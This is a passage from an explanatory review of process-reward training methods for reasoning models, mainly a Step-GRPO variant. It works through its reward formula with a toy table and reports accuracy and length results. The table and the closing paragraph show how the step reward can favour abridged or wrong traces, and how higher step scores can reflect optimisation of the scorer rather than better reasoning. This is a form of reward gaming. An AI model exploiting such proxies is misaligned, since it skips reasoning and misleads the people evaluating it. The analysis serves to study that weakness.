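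VeriGate can help a model learn from problems it can't yet solve, but it never rewards a correct solution for including every step. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, a correct solution gets the same credit whether it is full or abridged, and if every answer is right, no solution gets any credit. The method also needs a scoring model. The one used in the main experiments had 7 billion parameters, making it larger than the smaller model trained with VeriGate.

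### A step reward that favors fewer steps

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also call their method *Step-GRPO*, but it is unrelated to the method of the same name that counts words such as "Wait" and stops confident rollouts early. Theirs combines the scores from a process reward model into one reward per response, so every token in a response still gets the same advantage. The reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{n\ln(n+e)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}\,p_j$$

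where $n$ is the number of steps, $p_j$ is the score of step $j$, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each $i$. The weights favor early steps and steps with high scores. The factor $\ln(n+e)$ reduces the reward as the number of steps grows.

Suppose the scorer gives each good step 0.9 and each bad one 0.1. With the paper's settings, the pencil traces would earn:

| Trace | Step scores | Reward |
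|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.52 |
| Padded | Six scores of 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Abridged, if the scorer accepts the jump | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Abridged, if the scorer rejects the jump | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| C, wrong after a correct first step | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.57 |

The abridged solution gets a higher reward than the full one unless the scorer gives it less than about 0.68. C, which ends in a mistake, also gets a higher reward than the full solution, because its low-scoring second step gets almost no weight. A separate reward for correct answers, with a larger share of the total, should keep C from winning overall. It wouldn't move the full solution ahead of the abridged one, since both are correct.

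The method made a small model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, more accurate and its responses much shorter. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, and its average accuracy over six sets of problems rose from 48.3% to 52.5%. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, while its average response fell from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. Training cost about $38 and used a scorer of only 1.5 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o to filter the training problems.

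Average step scores rose as well, from 0.24 to 0.31 on AIME 2024. But this is weak evidence of better reasoning, because training rewarded high step scores. A step scorer also can't rate a missing step, so it can detect an omission only if the next step looks wrong without it.
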